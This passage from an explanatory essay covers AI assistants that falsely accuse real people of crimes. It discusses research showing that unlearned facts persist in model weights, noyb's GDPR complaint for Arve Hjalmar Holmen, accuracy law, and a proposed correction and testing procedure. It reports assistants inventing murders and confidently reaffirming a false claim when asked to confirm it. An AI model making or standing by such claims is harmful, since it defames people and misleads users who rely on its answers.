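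Removing the accusation from the model itself would be better, but OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this isn't currently feasible. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, so the influence of any one text spreads through the model and mixes with that of others. The European Data Protection Board (2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has adopted draft guidelines on collecting web pages to train AI. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the Board acknowledges in the guidelines that a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned.

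Researchers have had more success with single facts. Binns and Edwards describe work that traced facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, to particular computations inside a model. Engineers can edit such a fact, but the model may store it in more than one way. After an edit, the model might correctly answer "What did Piers Lanyon do?" and still answer "Piers Lanyon" when someone asks who burned down the boatyard.

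Experiments from 2024 suggest that when a language model is made to "unlearn" facts, the effect often doesn't last. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. Accuracy on the remaining facts returned to 88% of its original level. The retraining facts gave no clues to the others, so the models must have retained the knowledge even though it no longer appeared in their answers.

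Another 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested what happens to unlearned knowledge when developers compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, so an accusation could come back without anyone noticing. Newer methods may do better, and neither paper tested false accusations. Still, a company that relies on unlearning should test again every time it changes the model.

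Sometimes a model invents a crime because it has almost no information about a person. No text in its training data contains the accusation, so there is nothing to unlearn. Engineers can train the model not to make that claim about him, but it may still make up accusations against other people it has little information about. The lasting solution is to train it to say when it lacks information.

Training a new model from scratch takes too long to help one person, but it gives the company a chance to clean the data. OpenAI now uses a tool that masks names and other identifying details in its training text, which should protect many private people. If the tool masks Tasker's name in the reports of both the charge and its withdrawal, the model will learn about neither, which is better than learning only about the charge.

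### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three who had never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

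None of this had happened, but Trondheim was his home town and he did have three sons. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real gap between two of his sons. On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), Holmen had already contacted OpenAI and received only a "template-answer".

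noyb's complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Under Article 5, a company must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and adjust its model. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data, and suggested a fine.

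By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer told the story when asked about Holmen, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb accepted that a repeat was now less likely but pointed out that the original conversation still existed. The improvement came from a general change to the product, so the model itself may still have connected Holmen with a murder.

According to noyb's case page, the case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles it. noyb had tried to prevent this by arguing that OpenAI made its decisions in the United States and that its Dublin office mainly handled sales. Even if Holmen wins, this procedure is far too slow to help someone whom an assistant accuses on the night of a shooting.

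### What European law means by accurate

An AI company can argue that it warns users about mistakes and that its assistant only predicts plausible text. In 2024 a taskforce of European regulators concluded that such warnings help users but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports. Later that year Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR breaches, including a breach of the accuracy rule, according to Chiara (2025). OpenAI said it would appeal.

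The GDPR gives people rights to rectification (correction) and erasure. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* says the taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when correction isn't technically feasible. Erasure would satisfy Lanyon, who wants the arson claim to disappear, but it is a poor substitute for correction in Tasker's case, because the neighbours already know about the charge and need to hear that prosecutors dropped it.

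Regulators and scholars disagree about whether these rights apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argues that a model contains only fragments of words and statistical patterns, not information about a particular person. Binns and Edwards reply that a pattern can be information about someone. If a model has learned that "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is often followed by "Obama", it has learned a fact about Obama. They add that encrypted text is also unreadable, yet it counts as personal data when the company holds the key.

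Binns and Edwards have the better argument when a model reliably connects a real person with a real event. They accept that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, because the model may be combining a name with a crime by chance. But users will apply the answer to the real person either way, so a remedy shouldn't depend on how the model stores names.

Article 10 of the GDPR also sets a special rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. In *GC v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice applied it to search engines. If someone asks a search engine to remove links to old reports of a prosecution and it is entitled to keep them, it must still order its results to reflect the person's current legal position, with pages about that position first. The same rule would work very well for answers about Tasker. But noyb's complaint for Holmen relies only on the accuracy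 rule, and Chiara does not list Article 10 among the breaches in the Italian decision.

### Who should have to prove what

OpenAI asks people who request a correction for enough detail to establish that the statement is inaccurate. That is reasonable for a wrong birthday, but Lanyon may be unable to prove that he didn't set a fire. If he was asleep at home that night, he may have no witness.

A person the assistant has named as a suspect should only have to show the company what the assistant said, or describe it well enough for the company to reproduce it. The company should then have to find a source good enough to justify the accusation. If it can't find one, it should stop the assistant from making the claim, even if nobody has proved the claim false.

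This rule also deals with a minister who tries to suppress accurate reports that he took bribes. The company can cite the newspapers' evidence and keep the answer unless he produces something that undermines that evidence, such as a retraction or a court ruling. Tasker should only have to say that his case has changed, because the company can check the court record itself.

The company should also have to show that its remedy works. The taskforce took a similar view of OpenAI's duties under the GDPR, according to Mondaq. A person has to check the accusation against the sources, because asking the assistant whether it was right proves very little. When the Canadian regulators tested ChatGPT, it wrongly linked an academic to a research project and confidently repeated the claim when they asked it to confirm it.

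### A correction procedure

Companies must generally answer a GDPR request within one month, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The false rumour about Sunil Tripathi peaked and collapsed in a single night, so accusations of crime need much shorter deadlines. A company could reasonably commit itself to these:

| Time after the complaint | What the company does |
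|---|---|
| 1 hour if the crime happened in the past week, otherwise 24 hours | Suspends the accusation, but not the person's name |
| 3 days | Has a person check the sources, decide whether the claim is wrong or outdated, and find out where it came from |
| 7 days | Makes a lasting correction and tests it |
| 14 days | Informs earlier readers and sends the complainant its decision, with reasons and a way to appeal |
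| 30 days, and after every change to the model or its search system | Repeats the tests |

People could abuse the first step, since the company suspends the claim before anyone has checked it. The harm is usually small, because the assistant withholds one claim for at most three days. The company should make an exception for officials accused of misconduct in reputable reporting, since a minister might file a complaint three days before an election to keep the claim hidden until the vote.

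A few test questions aren't enough to show that the assistant has stopped accusing Lanyon. Suppose it still does so in one answer out of 200. If 100,000 people ask about the fire, about 500 of them will see the accusation. Twenty tests would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it, because the probability that none of the twenty answers contains it is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing the accusation at least once, the company would need about 600 tests, which software can run in minutes.

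The test questions should resemble what users ask. Some should name Lanyon, and others should mention only the fire. Some should assume his guilt, as in "Why did Lanyon do it?", and others should misspell his name or use another language. The company should run them with search on and off, and continue some conversations for several turns. It should also check that the assistant can still list Lanyon's articles and tell a worried neighbour that no source connects him with the crime.

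### Telling the people who read it

A newspaper rarely knows who read a false story, but an AI company may still have the conversations in which its assistant accused Lanyon. It could search them automatically for that claim and place a note where each user will see it:

> Earlier in this conversation, we said that Piers Lanyon set the Port Ellery fire. We had no source for this and should not have said it. Lanyon is the reporter who covered the fire, and our system confused him with the person he was writing about.

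The explanation in the last sentence matters. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that flammable materials in a closet had caused it, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the materials to explain the fire, but fewer did so if the correction offered another cause. An assistant can't name another culprit while the case is unresolved, but explaining how Lanyon's name came up may help in a similar way.

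The company won't reach everyone. Some users will have deleted the conversation or never signed in, and others will have shared a screenshot. An assistant that answers in public can post the correction directly under the original, but Grok's correction after Charlie Kirk's murder came after the wrong man's face had begun circulating. A note can also remind people of an accusation they had forgotten, so Lanyon should be able to decline it.

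Searching private conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. The company should look only for the false claim, use software rather than staff, and keep no list of who had asked about Lanyon.

Tasker shouldn't have to complain, since he may not know that the assistant mentioned him. Whenever an assistant names a suspect, the company can record the case and check it regularly until it ends. If prosecutors drop the charge, the company can send the update to everyone who got his name from the assistant and still has the conversation.
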